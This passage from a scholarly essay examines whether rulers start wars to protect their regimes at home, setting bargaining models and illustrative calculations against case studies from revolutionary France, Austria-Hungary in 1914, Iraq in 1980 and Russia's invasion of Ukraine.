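Fearon is also sceptical that two states would fight when each prefers peace as long as the other does not attack, since they could talk. Acharya and Ramsay model why talking might not be so simple. The two countries are slightly unsure how much either would gain by attacking a rival that held back, and each receives imperfect information about that gain. A government whose information suggests a small gain must still consider that its rival's information may suggest a larger one.

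### The dilemma between regimes

Governments can also alarm each other without weapons. Suppose one government funds independent newspapers and opposition groups in another country, and considers this harmless help for people who want a say in how they live. The rulers of that country see a foreign state paying their opponents. They close the newspapers, arrest the organisers and perhaps begin spreading propaganda abroad. The first government takes the arrests as proof that the regime is hostile, and gives the opposition more money.

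Both of Jervis's conditions have a parallel here. Rulers may be unable to tell support for a free press from the first stage of a plan to overthrow them, since the same newspaper could serve either purpose. They also have more to fear if unrest is easier to spread than to contain. After the Napoleonic Wars, foreign revolutions could encourage groups in Austria that wanted to upset the existing order, but they did not threaten to set off unrest in England. The Austrian minister Metternich therefore claimed a right to supervise the politics of the Italian states. He reasoned that a state's mistakes at home could disturb its neighbours and so interfered in their affairs. British leaders, who felt safer, rejected this doctrine.

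President Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev had a similar argument in Vienna in 1961. Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union was trying to eliminate free systems in countries associated with the United States while objecting to any effort to do the same to communism. Khrushchev replied that his government was only predicting communism's victory, not imposing it on anyone, and that an idea could not be "chained or burned". Both men said that peoples should choose for themselves, and each suspected the other's government of preventing it.

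Denison (2021), in *The folly of a democracy-based grand strategy*, sees the same problem in President Biden's Summit for Democracy. He argues that the summit made relations less stable by increasing fears for regime security in China and Russia, whose leaders already tended to blame popular uprisings on the West. *The 'regime security dilemma' in US–China relations* (2019), published by the Australian research institute ASPI, applies the idea to China. It also quotes the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who thinks that China's form of government will have little effect on its behaviour because democracies care about security as much as other states do. If Mearsheimer is right, ending US efforts to promote democracy in China would do little to reduce the rivalry.

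Rulers who fear foreign support for their opponents are sometimes right. The foreign government may hope that they fall, in which case the two sides' aims conflict. Even a sincere promise not to interfere may not reassure them. Jervis notes that Stalin understood that contact with Westerners and knowledge of life in the West would weaken people's faith in communism, as later happened among Soviet elites in the 1980s. Stalin also needed foreign enemies to justify his absolute power, so a friendlier United States would have made his repression harder to defend at home.

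## A rival's threat to domestic political control as a reason for war

Stalin feared ordinary contact with the West, but other rulers have had more to fear from foreign money, weapons or armies. Only some of these dangers change each side's odds of winning a war, and a rival could remove only some of them even if it wanted to. The bargaining models therefore fit some regime threats better than others.

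### Four ways a rival can weaken a government at home

A rival can endanger a government by setting an example. When people see a neighbouring country grow richer under a different system, or throw out a ruler much like their own, they may decide they could do the same. The rival need not intend this, and its example does not change the military balance between the two states.

A government can also try to subvert another by paying its opponents, broadcasting propaganda or arming rebels. After the 2006 war in southern Lebanon, Iran helped to rebuild schools, clinics, bridges and roads, and advertised its help on billboards. *Promoting Authoritarianism Abroad* notes that Iran sent most of the aid through Hezbollah, a militant organisation that was subverting the Lebanese state. Subversion shifts military power if it builds a force that could fight in a war, as Hezbollah could. Newspapers and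 broadcasts shift it only if they persuade soldiers to desert.

A new technology may defeat the tools a government uses to control its population, such as censorship and surveillance. Short-wave radio carried foreign broadcasts past Soviet censors, and the state put great effort into jamming them. Advanced AI might weaken control in similar ways. Such a technology can spread through ordinary trade, whatever the rival's government wants. It does not in itself make the rival more likely to win a war, though a technology that helps protesters communicate will often help soldiers too.

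A rival may become able to remove a ruler by force, or to coerce one by threatening to do so. An army that can reach the capital has this ability, and so does an air force that can find and kill a head of government. This shift in military power may be narrow. If a new missile threatens the president's office but not the army, the country can defend its borders as well as before, but the president has more reason to give in to the rival's demands.

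An attack meant only to stop the influence of a rival's example or the spread of an uncensored technology falls outside Levy's narrow definition of preventive war, but the motive can be just as strong. A ruler who expects to lose control at home can hope for less from peace each year, and he may want to fight while he can still order an attack. Unrest can also cause an ordinary shift in power between states if it splits the army or ties it down at home.

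### Revolutions and ideological enemies

The political scientist Stephen Walt argues that states respond to threats, which depend on a rival's distance, offensive weapons and apparent hostility as well as its power. *Revolution and War* (Walt 2013, first published in 1996) applies this idea to revolutions. A revolution makes a state's strength hard to judge, because nobody knows how well a purged or newly raised army will fight. Each side also exaggerates the other's hostility and overestimates both its own vulnerability and its enemy's. A neighbouring king may fear that the revolution will soon reach his own capital, yet believe exiles who tell him that the new government would collapse quickly if attacked. The revolutionaries may expect an invasion but also think the king's subjects would welcome them as liberators. Both sides then think that war is necessary and will be easy, a state of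 mind Walt describes as a "bizarre combination of optimism and paranoia" (University of Chicago Magazine 1996).

Walt argues that revolutions are usually harder to spread, and harder to reverse, than either side expects. His theory explains how even a small threat to a regime can cause a war, but it doesn't give a well-informed ruler a reason to start one.

In *The Clash of Ideologies*, Haas (2012) finds similar fears wherever leaders have very different ideologies, by which he means their preferred political order, such as monarchy, communism or liberal democracy. Leaders expect an ideological enemy to eventually turn hostile, even if it is friendly now. They also fear that its successes will encourage sympathisers in their own country, perhaps to the point of revolution, and that it will help them. Converting the enemy to their own system would remove both worries, so leaders of almost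 every ideology have tried to export their regimes, sometimes by force.

Haas argues that fear of subversion outweighed an obvious military danger in the 1930s. British and French conservatives resisted an alliance with the Soviet Union while Germany was rearming, and the French prime minister, Léon Blum, complained that a "psychosis" about communism was neutralising the fear of Germany. Some of the British evidence is less clear. In March 1939 the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, wrote that Russia's motives had little to do with liberty and that it only wanted to set other countries quarrelling, which is mostly a worry about Soviet foreign policy rather than revolution in Britain. Fear of communism delayed an alliance, but it did not lead Britain or France to attack the Soviet Union.

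Haas's better evidence comes from comparing parties within one country, which often see the same foreign state very differently. The parties face the same balance of power, so it cannot explain their disagreement. But they may differ in their general willingness to go to war, as well as in their ideological distance from the foreign state. Gries (2022), in *Beyond Power Politics*, reviews research finding that right-wing governments are generally more prone to war, so parties might disagree about a rival even if neither felt threatened at home.

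States have often forced regimes on other countries. The political scientist John Owen has counted more than 200 occasions since 1500, or about one every two and a half years, on which a state used force to change or preserve another country's institutions. Haas cites this count in support of his theory, but the support is weaker than it looks, because an army that is winning a war for other reasons may also impose its own system on the land it occupies. Stalin described the Second World War this way to the Yugoslav communist Milovan Djilas: "Everyone imposes his own system as far as his army can reach." The count also leaves out rulers who feared a foreign example but stayed at peace, so it cannot show how often such fear leads to war.

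Rulers react differently to the same revolution. In *Revolutionary Waves*, Nelson compares reactions to the American Revolution and the Dutch Patriot revolt, the European revolutions of 1820–21, and the Iranian revolution. He argues that a ruler's fear of contagion depends mainly on whether he already faces significant domestic opposition of the same kind, and much less on what the revolutionary state does. Rulers who face such opposition become hostile to the revolutionary state and align with others in the same position, sometimes against their geopolitical interests. This could explain cases that ideological distance does not, such as the French monarchy's decision to fight on the side of the American republic. Perhaps the monarchy did not yet see a comparable movement among its own subjects.

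### Wars over another state's policies

Eguia (2019), in *Regime Change*, models countries that object to what another government does within its own borders, whereas most bargaining models describe two states dividing something, such as territory. Any major power can attack to install a government whose policies it prefers, and every other country can spend resources to help either side. His examples are the American-led interventions in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya. The United States was overwhelmingly stronger than Afghanistan in both 2000 and 2001. Eguia argues that it attacked in 2001 because its leaders had come to see the country as enough of a nuisance to be worth a war.

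In the model, an attack's chance of success equals the attackers' share of both sides' total spending on the fight. Suppose a government's policy does 10 worth of harm to another country, an invasion costs 2 to launch, and the attacker spends another 3 on fighting. If the target has spent 1 on defence, the attack succeeds three times out of four, so it prevents 7.5 worth of harm on average and costs 5. If the target has spent 3, the chance falls to a half and the attacker only breaks even. Eguia finds that, under some conditions, a threatened government arms just enough to leave its enemy indifferent between war and peace, so war is possible but not certain.

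Countries do each other more of this harm when travel and communication connect them more closely, so the model predicts more interventions. If closer contact doubled the harm in the example to 20, an attack on the better-armed target would be worth 10 and still cost 5. Intervention is also more likely if the target is small or prefers an extreme policy, or if the attacker expects to govern the target well afterwards.

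Eguia argues that the root cause of these wars is an inability to commit to a compromise over policy. He assumes this inability in his model, where a target government that survives always carries out its preferred policy. A real government that expected an invasion could expel foreign exiles or close a radio station, but the model cannot show whether that would be enough to prevent the invasion. Eguia also treats each country as a single actor, although a ruler may see great harm in another country's policy that his citizens would welcome, such as uncensored broadcasts in their own language.

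### An argument for war in five premises

These theories suggest an argument that a frightened ruler might find persuasive:

1. He values staying in office above almost everything else.
2. The danger from the rival will grow.
3. The rival cannot credibly promise to stop it.
4. A war would end it.
5. Cheaper measures would not be enough.

Political scientists commonly assume that leaders want above all to stay in power. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) gives the example of Plutarco Calles of Mexico, who crippled the economy to secure his power and prepared its recovery only before he left voluntarily. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, found that only about 8 per cent of leaders who lost office by regular means, such as an election, went on to suffer exile, jail or death. Among those who lost it irregularly, for example in a coup, 80 per cent did. The assumption is therefore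 more plausible for a dictator at risk of a coup than for a prime minister who can retire safely.

A threat to his regime could lead such a dictator to choose a war that will probably remove him from office. Suppose, with invented numbers, that office is worth 1 a year to him and that he values each year 0.9 times as much as the year before. If he were sure of never losing office, it would be worth 10 to him. If a neighbour's propaganda creates a 20 per cent risk of overthrow every year, the value of office falls to 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 3.6. A war that would end the danger for good is worth 10 multiplied by his chance of surviving it in office, so he would prefer war to peace whenever that chance is above 36 per cent.

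Harsher punishment does not necessarily make a leader more cautious. Suppose that prison adds a further loss of 5. If he would go to prison whether he fell to a revolt or to a lost war, he still needs a 36 per cent chance of surviving the war to choose it, because the prospect of prison makes both peace and war worse. A leader who could retire safely if he kept the peace, and would go to prison only after a lost war, needs a 57 per cent chance.

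Revolutions seldom spread. Black (2012), in *The Spread of Violent Civil Conflict*, finds that civil wars also rarely spread to other countries and that states can prevent them from doing so, although American policymakers often justify intervention by saying that a civil war will otherwise spread. *Springs and their offspring* reports that some scholars think fears of "falling dominoes" reflect leaders' paranoia more than international politics, but it argues that connections such as the one between the uprising in Tunisia and Saudi intervention in Bahrain still need explaining.

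Political change sometimes spreads from one country to another. Transitions to democracy tend to cluster in time and place, as they did in eastern Europe in 1989. Solingen, in *Of Dominoes and Firewalls*, attributes the variation in spread partly to how well news travels and partly to whether politicians in other countries help or block the change. A ruler therefore has reason to wait and see whether an uprising spreads to other countries before it reaches his own. In the illustration, an even chance that the danger will disappear within a year raises the threshold for attacking now from 36 to 72 per cent.

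**Could the rival stop it, and would war end it?** Both answers depend on where the danger comes from.

| Source of the danger | Could the rival credibly promise to stop it? | Would defeating the rival end it? |
|---|---|---|
| Its example | Hardly, since it would have to become poorer or less free | Perhaps, but exiles and sympathisers could keep the idea alive |
| Subversion | Partly, since it could close radio stations but still pay opponents in secret | Yes, if the opponents depended on its help |
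| Technology that defeats censorship | Only if it controls the companies and the knowledge | No, if other countries can supply the technology |
| Ability to remove the ruler | Only if it disarms and cannot quickly rearm | Yes, until it rearms |

Governments have exchanged promises not to subvert each other. In the Anglo-Soviet trade agreement of 1921, each side undertook not to spread hostile propaganda against the other. In 1923 Britain accused the Soviet government of breaking this promise and threatened to cancel the agreement, and the Soviet government gave way on most points. Because Britain could punish a breach without going to war, the promise had some value even though the Soviet Union had not fully kept it. A rival also need not remove the whole danger. A ruler with a 50 per cent chance of surviving a war would prefer peace if the rival cut his yearly risk of overthrow from 20 per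 cent to less than 11 per cent.

The claim that war would end the danger has the most evidence against it. Defeat often brings rulers down. Goemans explains that defeat makes a leader look incompetent and gives officers who fear for their careers more to gain from a coup and a better chance of success. *War outcomes and leader tenure* argues that earlier studies overlooked whether people blame the leader for entering the war and whether domestic institutions make it possible to remove him. A ruler who starts a preventive war is very likely to be blamed for entering it.

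Victory may not help the ruler much. Goemans reports that *International Conflict and the Tenure of Leaders* (Chiozza and Goemans 2004) found that winning does not significantly lengthen a leader's time in office. That result is an average over many kinds of conflict, and victory might do more for a ruler whose enemy was the main source of his troubles. But if Nelson is right, most of the danger comes from opposition at home, which would remain after a victory abroad. A government installed to replace the hostile one may not last. *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change and the Survival of Leaders* argues that leaders installed by a foreign army are more likely to lose power by force, especially when the invader changes the leader but neglects the institutions that would support him. If the ruler in the illustration still faced a 10 per cent yearly risk after winning, he would need a 68 per cent chance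 of surviving the war.

Chiozza and Goemans, in *Peace Through Insecurity*, found that leaders become less likely to start a conflict as their risk of losing office rises, which is evidence against the idea that insecurity commonly drives rulers to war. Goemans's later work limits this objection, since he found that conflict barely affects the risk of regular removal but significantly affects the risk of a coup or other irregular removal. Attacking another country can help a ruler deal with disloyal soldiers. In 1978 Idi Amin of Uganda sent troops into Tanzania in pursuit of mutineers, and contemporaries agreed that his main purpose was to deal with a threat from his own army. A war that a leader starts for its effects at home is called a diversionary war. The foreign state does not have to be dangerous, so such cases cannot show that rulers attack because a rival threatens their regime.

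**Alternatives to war.** A ruler can censor newspapers, jam broadcasts, arrest organisers or buy off discontented groups without risking defeat by a foreign army. Suppose these measures reduce the yearly value of office by a tenth and lower the risk of overthrow to 5 per cent. Office is then worth about 6.2, and war looks better only if his chance of surviving it is above 62 per cent. He can also make concessions to the opposition or cooperate with other rulers who fear the same kind of revolution.

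These measures can fail, especially against a technology that defeats censorship. Repression also depends on police and soldiers, who may refuse to act against a crowd or may seize power themselves. But a ruler who cannot trust his security forces takes a great risk by sending them to war. The argument is strongest when a ruler has a loyal and capable army but is losing control of what his people read, hear and organise, and can trace that loss to a single foreign state he expects to beat.

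### The ruler's interest and the country's

The illustration counts only what happens to the ruler, not to the people who would die in the war or the citizens who might be better off if he fell. If he has a 40 per cent chance of surviving the war in office, he values war at 4 and peace at 3.6, so he attacks for a gain of about 0.4. If everyone else loses a total of 5 from the war, their loss is far larger than his gain. He would keep the peace if he had to bear even a tenth of that loss himself.

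A ruler can gain from a war even if the state may not, as in Powell's example of two factions. In Fearon's model, by contrast, a state goes to war because it would do worse in peace. Debs and Goemans, in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, find that leaders are more willing to make concessions when the outcome of a dispute has less effect on their hold on office, and when losing office brings milder punishment. Their theory successfully predicts which kinds of non-democratic regime become involved in wars.

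A difference between a ruler's interests and his country's can also prolong a war. In earlier work, Goemans examined why German and Russian leaders kept fighting the First World War after realising they were losing. What they expected to happen to them after losing office could explain this, but their overall chance of losing it could not. This evidence concerns leaders already at war, and a ruler still at peace has safer choices.

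Citizens sometimes share a ruler's fear, especially if they expect his fall to bring civil war or foreign occupation. His opponents may instead see the rival as a possible friend. Haas finds that liberals and reformers in Muslim-majority countries are often much less hostile to the United States than other political groups there, even when they strongly oppose particular American policies.

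## Wars fought partly to protect a regime at home

A ruler who goes to war to protect his own position will usually say he is protecting the country, and he may believe it. To tell the two motives apart, historians need evidence that only one of them would produce.

### Telling the motives apart

Much of what rulers do fits either motive. Hughes (2023) points out in *Plan Z* that every motive commonly attributed to Vladimir Putin would have led him to oppose Ukraine's entry into NATO. A Russian leader who feared an invasion would want to keep NATO away from his border, and one who hoped to control Ukraine would not want NATO to protect it.

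Suppose a historian starts out thinking that a ruler was equally likely to have gone to war for military reasons or to protect his regime. Evidence that he opposed his neighbour's alliance doesn't change the odds, because he would have opposed it in either case. But if he also demanded that the neighbour close its newspapers, and six in ten rulers who feared for their regime would do that compared with one in ten who feared an army, the odds of a regime motive rise to six to one.

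| Evidence | What a military motive predicts | What a regime motive predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Private records | Talk of armies, weapons and borders | Talk of unrest, propaganda and disloyal subjects |
| Timing of complaints | They follow arms purchases and new alliances | They follow revolutions, elections and protests |
| Concessions refused | The ruler rejects offers that leave the military danger in place | He rejects even offers that would remove it |
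| War aims | Neutrality, disarmament or a buffer of territory | A friendlier government, or control of the neighbour's press, schools and parties |

Private records are the best evidence that a ruler went to war partly to protect his regime, though he may hide his fear of revolt even from his ministers. A plan to remove the neighbour's government is weaker evidence, because an attacker worried only about weapons may also want new leaders if it does not trust the old ones to keep a promise. In 2026, for example, Israel hoped for regime change in Iran although its own government was in no danger from Iranian ideas. A ruler may also want land or glory, or see a chance that will not come again.

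### The monarchies and revolutionary France, 1792

Austrian and Prussian complaints about France peaked in the summer of 1791, after revolutionaries caught Louis XVI trying to flee. In August the two countries' rulers declared at Pillnitz that they would act to restore him if the other powers joined in, knowing that Britain would not. Louis accepted a constitution in September, and the Austrian emperor Leopold II, the French queen's brother, then treated the matter as largely settled. He probably did not expect the Revolution to reach Vienna, since he relaxed so soon.

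French military strength did not alarm Austria and Prussia much either. A large part of the French officer corps had left the country, and the mass conscription that made France dangerous began only in 1793. Both monarchies expected an easy war and discussed what they would gain from it. Prussia wanted Polish land, and Austria hoped to exchange the distant Austrian Netherlands for Bavaria.

France declared war on 20 April 1792, and the regime motive is easier to find in Paris. Jacques-Pierre Brissot, a leading deputy, argued that a war would consolidate the Revolution and expose traitors at court. Louis wanted a war because he hoped that defeat would restore his authority. In December 1791 he wrote privately that France could not sustain even half a campaign. The deputies could point to a foreign danger, since armed French nobles had gathered across the border in the Rhineland. But the Elector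 of Trier, their main host, ordered them to disperse around the new year, and France went to war anyway. Brissot and Louis were each using a foreign war to win a domestic struggle, which makes this partly a diversionary war.

The invaders' public aims became more political once the war had begun. In July their commander, the Duke of Brunswick, denied any wish for conquest and threatened Paris with vengeance if anyone harmed the royal family. The monarchies feared the French example, but they had tolerated it for almost three years. They went to war when France attacked them and they expected to gain from fighting.

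### Austria-Hungary and Serbia, 1914

Austria-Hungary had more than ten times Serbia's population, so Serbia could not defeat it alone. Serbia could do the most harm through the empire's own subjects, who included millions of South Slavs whom Serbian nationalists hoped to unite with Serbia. In the Balkan Wars of 1912–13, Serbia nearly doubled its territory. This success made it more attractive to South Slavs in the empire, and its army, now larger, could tie down Austrian troops if Austria-Hungary fought Russia.

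The emperor's ministers discussed both dangers when they met on 7 July. The foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, warned that the empire's South Slavs and Romanians would see hesitation as weakness and feel more drawn to the neighbouring states. He wanted to settle accounts with Serbia before this development became impossible to stop, as he feared it might. His reasoning was preventive, but much of the decline he feared was a loss of authority over the empire's own population.

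Austria-Hungary's ultimatum of 23 July made ten demands, which concerned propaganda, nationalist societies, schoolteachers, disloyal officials, arms smuggling and the murder of the archduke. None required Serbia to reduce its army. Austria-Hungary complained that Serbia had broken its 1909 promise to be a good neighbour, and demanded that Austrian officials help to suppress subversion inside Serbia. In the terms of the bargaining models, Austria-Hungary no longer trusted Serbia's promises and wanted to enforce them itself.

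Serbia accepted most of the demands but refused to let Austrian officials take part in the murder inquiry, and Austria-Hungary broke off relations at once. This is weak evidence that the inquiry itself mattered much, because on 7 July all the ministers except the Hungarian premier, István Tisza, had already agreed that a purely diplomatic success would be worthless. They wanted demands that Serbia would almost certainly reject. The emperor had written to Germany that Serbia must be "eliminated as a political power-factor in the Balkans", a much broader aim than silencing propaganda.

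Greed for land explains little of the decision to go to war. The ministers agreed, at Tisza's insistence, to annex no Serbian territory beyond small border corrections, partly because more Slavic subjects would have made the problem at home worse. Opportunity explains more of the timing, since the murder had won the empire sympathy and Germany had promised support for its own reasons. Prestige also mattered, but it is hard to separate from domestic control because ministers expected the empire's subjects to notice any humiliation.

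Austria-Hungary in 1914 has the clearest regime motive of these older cases, but even there the motive cannot be separated from a threat to the state. Loyalty to the dynasty held the empire together, and if that loyalty had failed, the empire would have lost provinces and perhaps ceased to exist.

### Iraq's invasion of Iran, 1980

Iran's revolution of February 1979 alarmed Iraq's leaders, who were mostly Sunni Muslims ruling a Shia majority. Iran's new ruler, Ayatollah Khomeini, was a Shia cleric who called for Islamic revolution elsewhere. In November Saddam Hussein complained that the revolution seemed designed to harm Iraq.

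The political scientist Gregory Gause infers from the timing of Iraq's invasion of Iran that protecting the Iraqi regime was a motive. As The Wilson Quarterly's *The Devil Made Him Do It* summarises his argument, Iraq attacked in September 1980, after Iranian leaders had called for revolt in Iraq and begun to support one, and after Iraqi Shia had shown serious discontent. It had not exploited the Shah's troubles from 1977 onwards, or attacked in 1979 when the revolution devastated Iran's officer corps.

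The delay has other possible explanations. Saddam became president only in July 1979, and Iran's position kept getting worse. Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage that November, which isolated the country, and the government purged its armed forces again after a failed coup in July 1980. A leader who only wanted to exploit Iran's weakness might have waited just as long. Saddam's complaints also began early and were partly about land. Musings on Iraq's *Saddam's Early Years (1979-80)* dates them to the end of October 1979, when he raised the issue of control over the Shatt al-Arab, the border river that Iraqi ships use to reach the Gulf. He also demanded two border towns, and autonomy for Iran's Kurds and Arabs, which would have weakened Iran's government at home.

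American forces captured many Iraqi records in 2003, including recordings of Saddam's meetings. *Saddam Hussein and His Advisers Discussing Iraq's Decision to Go to War* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1980) is a transcript from 16 September, six days before the full invasion. Saddam reported that Iraqi troops had retaken about 250 square kilometres of borderland and that the Shatt al-Arab was next. He said that Iraq, if it had the strength, would take its land back from any ruler, "be it the Shah of Iran or Khomeini", even if Iran's new government had done nothing wrong. He described the legal arguments as a weapon to use on public opinion.

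He also explained that Iraq had accepted an unfavourable border in 1975 because its war against Kurdish rebels had used up nearly all its artillery ammunition. The air force had three heavy bombs left, and the Soviet Union could supply only 1,200 shells, enough for half a day. Izzat al-Duri, one of his closest colleagues, called the moment a historic chance that would raise Iraq's standing among the Arabs.

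The meeting is strong evidence that territory, opportunity and prestige motivated Saddam, but weaker evidence that he was not also trying to protect his regime. Territory and domestic control were already linked, because in the 1975 agreement Iraq had given up its claim to the whole waterway in exchange for Iran ending its help to the Kurdish rebels. Saddam complained at the meeting that Iran was again supporting the rebel leader's sons. He was also speaking to men whose loyalty he needed, so he had little reason to tell them that he feared a revolt.

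Scholars who have used these records mostly find mixed motives. *Deterrence Lessons Iraq* concludes that the records give no complete account of the decision to go to war in 1980 but support both a defensive and an offensive rationale. In FPRI's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011), Hal Brands similarly argues that Saddam wanted the bomb both to deter Iran and Israel and for offensive purposes. Woods, Murray and colleagues interviewed five senior Iraqi officers for *Saddam's Generals* (2011), though they warn that such witnesses remember selectively. They found that Iraq's leaders had no clear strategic vision when the war began, so it is risky to credit Saddam with one overriding purpose.

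A later history by Murray and Woods puts more emphasis on ambition. According to Musings on Iraq's *Review Williamson Murray Kevin Woods, The Iran-Iraq War* (2024), it portrays two leaders with expansionist visions and no understanding of military affairs. MERIP's *Murray and Woods, The Iran-Iraq War* (2015) objects that the book attributes Iraqi suspicions of the United States to paranoia, although Iraq was right that the United States and Israel were supplying Iran with weapons. Saddam's fears in 1980 also had some basis, because Iran was encouraging his opponents, though he exaggerated many plots. That danger probably made him more willing to fight, while Iran's weakness persuaded him that he could win.

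### Three explanations of Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and backed a separatist war in eastern Ukraine, then launched a full invasion on 24 February 2022. No one outside the Kremlin can consult Russian records like those available for Iraq, so scholars rely mainly on speeches, interviews, diplomacy and the conduct of the war.

In *Putin's Preventive War* (*International Security*, winter 2024/25), the political scientist Barry Posen argues that Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was a preventive war, because Ukrainian membership of NATO would have shifted the balance of power irretrievably against Russia. He finds evidence that Russian officials in general, and not just Putin, saw membership as a threat and tried to prevent it by other means. He also finds evidence that their fears had some basis in fact, that membership was a real prospect, and that time was running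 out to stop it by force. The theory of preventive war leads him to expect all of these if membership threatened such a shift, according to an extract published by Russia Matters (*Putin's Preventive War*, 2025).

Posen describes the military danger in an interview on The International Security Podcast, *Putin's Preventive War* (2025). Ukraine and Russia share about 2,000 kilometres of land border, some of it close to the radars that would warn Russia of a nuclear attack. Since the Kosovo War of 1999, Russian military writers had feared that American precision weapons could destroy their command systems. Posen thinks Russian planners would connect such a strike with a nuclear first strike, which works best against an enemy that can no longer give orders. Ukraine had never received a Membership Action Plan, NATO's usual programme for preparing candidates, but he argues that NATO had already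 done almost everything such a plan involves, so admitting Ukraine was "an afternoon's work". He also cites the American director of national intelligence, Avril Haines, who said Putin saw that military action "would only get more difficult" with time.

In *What Putin Fears Most*, Person and McFaul (2022) argue that Putin feared a successful democracy next door. He regarded Ukrainians as close kin of the Russians, so if Ukrainians removed a corrupt government and prospered, Russians might try to do the same. Person and McFaul point out that Putin's attitude to NATO changed. In 2000 he suggested that Russia might join the alliance. In 2002 he hardly reacted when NATO prepared to admit Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and he said that relations between Ukraine and NATO were a matter for the two of them. His policy towards the West hardened after popular uprisings in Georgia in 2003 and Ukraine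 in 2004, the protests in Moscow in 2011–12, and Ukraine's second revolution in 2014.

Goldgeier and Taylor (2025) argue in *NATO Did Not Cause Putin's Imperial War* that Putin wanted to rule Ukraine because he believed it belonged to Russia. In 1994, as a city official, he told a German diplomat that Crimea and eastern Ukraine had always been Russian land. In 2008 he told President George W. Bush that Ukraine was "not even a state". During the pandemic he worked on a 5,000-word historical essay which concluded that Ukraine could be truly sovereign only in partnership with Russia. Goldgeier and Taylor think that he had long hoped to control the country through friendly politicians and economic pressure, and that he invaded after those methods failed and his advisers told him an invasion would be easy.

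In this account, too, Putin saw a closing window, fearing that he would "lose" Ukraine if he waited. Under Levy's narrow definition, the war would still not be preventive unless Putin also feared a shift in military power.

### Testing the three explanations

The timing of Putin's complaints partly supports Person and McFaul's argument. But the uprisings in Georgia and Ukraine also brought in governments that wanted to join the West, so the foreign example and the military danger arrived together. The Moscow protests of 2011–12 are better evidence, because they threatened Putin without changing any country's alliances. Russia's invasion of Georgia in August 2008 is evidence against the argument, because it came almost five years after the Georgian revolution but four months after NATO declared that Georgia and Ukraine would one day become members.

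Ukraine had no new uprising before Russia invaded in 2022. Mass protests did shake Belarus in 2020–21 and Kazakhstan in January 2022, but both governments survived with Russian help. The protests may have revived Putin's fear of revolt, but they do not explain why he attacked Ukraine. Posen doubts that Putin invaded because he feared Ukraine's democracy, since Putin's position at home looked strong and that democracy was not obviously thriving. He adds that a ruler who uses foreign enemies to justify tight control needs those enemies, and so has little reason to defeat them. Goldgeier and Taylor can point to a setback for Putin in Ukraine itself. Early in 2021, President Volodymyr Zelensky moved against the television stations and party of Viktor Medvedchuk, Putin's closest ally there. This reduced Russian influence over Ukraine but did not create a new military danger or threaten Putin's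 rule in Moscow.

Posen's main argument against the imperial explanation is that Putin passed up better chances to conquer Ukraine. The Ukrainian army was close to collapse in 2014, and in 2019–20 the first impeachment of President Trump had soured American relations with Ukraine. Posen reasons that a committed imperialist would have taken the country then. Goldgeier and Taylor answer that Putin still hoped to control it without a large war, through the Minsk agreements, which would have given special status to two eastern regions. The missed chances are also a problem for Posen's theory. A state that expects its position to decline should attack while its enemy is weakest, and Ukraine was far weaker in 2014 than in 2022. His theory works only if the danger of NATO membership grew faster than Ukraine's ability to resist, and he concedes that it cannot explain exactly when a war begins.

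The evidence is mixed on how much military danger Russia faced. Goldgeier and Taylor note that by 2014 the United States had withdrawn 80 per cent of its troops and all of its roughly 6,000 main battle tanks from Europe. France and Germany had blocked a Membership Action Plan for Ukraine in 2008, and shortly before the invasion the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, told Putin that Ukraine would not join NATO for thirty years. Person and McFaul add that NATO would never admit a country that Russian troops partly occupied, so Putin already had a veto over Ukraine's membership. Posen could reply that Scholz's successors were free to change their minds. In 2008 William Burns, then the American ambassador in Moscow, described Ukrainian membership as "the brightest of all red lines" for the Russian elite.

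Hughes examines a more specific fear, that American missiles in Ukraine could help disarm Russia in a first strike. He argues that launchers in Romania and Poland could already reach Moscow. He also argues that the United States could probably have disarmed Russia in the mid-2000s, when Russia's nuclear forces were weak, but showed no interest in doing so. Russia then used up a large share of its own cruise missiles on Ukraine, which would be an odd choice if its government were worried about the nuclear balance.

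The views of Russian experts also only partly support the preventive explanation. Members of the foreign policy elite saw NATO as a danger, as Posen expects, but several of the best known did not think the danger justified a war. Hughes cites Sergei Karaganov, a former adviser to Putin, who wrote before the invasion that NATO was not an immediate threat and that invading would be "simply senseless". Afterwards he called the war inevitable. The American realist John Mearsheimer, who blames NATO's expansion for the war, said nine days before the full invasion that Putin had no intention of attacking.

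Both sides of the debate also cite refused concessions. Posen stresses that Russia asked for a guarantee that Ukraine would never join NATO and that the American and NATO replies offered nothing on that point. But American officials had signalled that they would discuss limits on missiles, and Putin did not take up the offer. According to Goldgeier and Taylor, he reportedly rejected a deal early in the war that would have kept Ukraine out of NATO. In 2025 he turned down a Trump administration proposal that would have ruled out NATO membership for Ukraine, lifted sanctions and recognised Russian conquests in some form. Putin's refusals are the strongest evidence against a purely military motive, but they are not conclusive. He may have expected to win more by fighting on, or doubted that a later Ukrainian government would keep the bargain. Ukraine had been officially neutral until 2014 and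 later wrote the goal of NATO membership into its constitution.

The war aims are harder to explain in this way. Russia demanded official status for the Russian language, the dissolution of "nationalist" parties and protection for the branch of the Orthodox Church under Moscow. In occupied areas it has imposed Russian schoolbooks and citizenship, and it has deported thousands of children. None of these policies protects military sites such as radar stations. A ruler afraid of Ukrainian democracy might want to ban parties, but he would have little use for new history textbooks in occupied schools. These policies fit the imperial explanation best.

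Hughes concludes that Russia's diplomacy, forces, objectives and red lines are hard to reconcile with a mainly military motive. He does not try to choose between the other explanations. He argues that a ruler protecting his regime would have needed only a change of government in Kyiv, whereas an imperial ruler would also have wanted annexation or a formal union. Russia declared four more Ukrainian provinces annexed in September 2022. This favours the imperial explanation, but less strongly because Russia's first plan, to seize Kyiv quickly, had already failed.

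### The exchange between Posen and his critics

The dispute continued in *Correspondence* (Goldgeier, Taylor and Posen 2026), in the spring 2026 issue of *International Security*. Goldgeier and Taylor accuse Posen of looking only for evidence that would confirm his explanation. They argue that he set the imperial argument aside because the information needed to judge it might not be available for many years, if ever, yet wrote confidently about what Putin and his advisers feared, which is no easier to know. They add that NATO took its steps with Ukraine as a substitute for membership.

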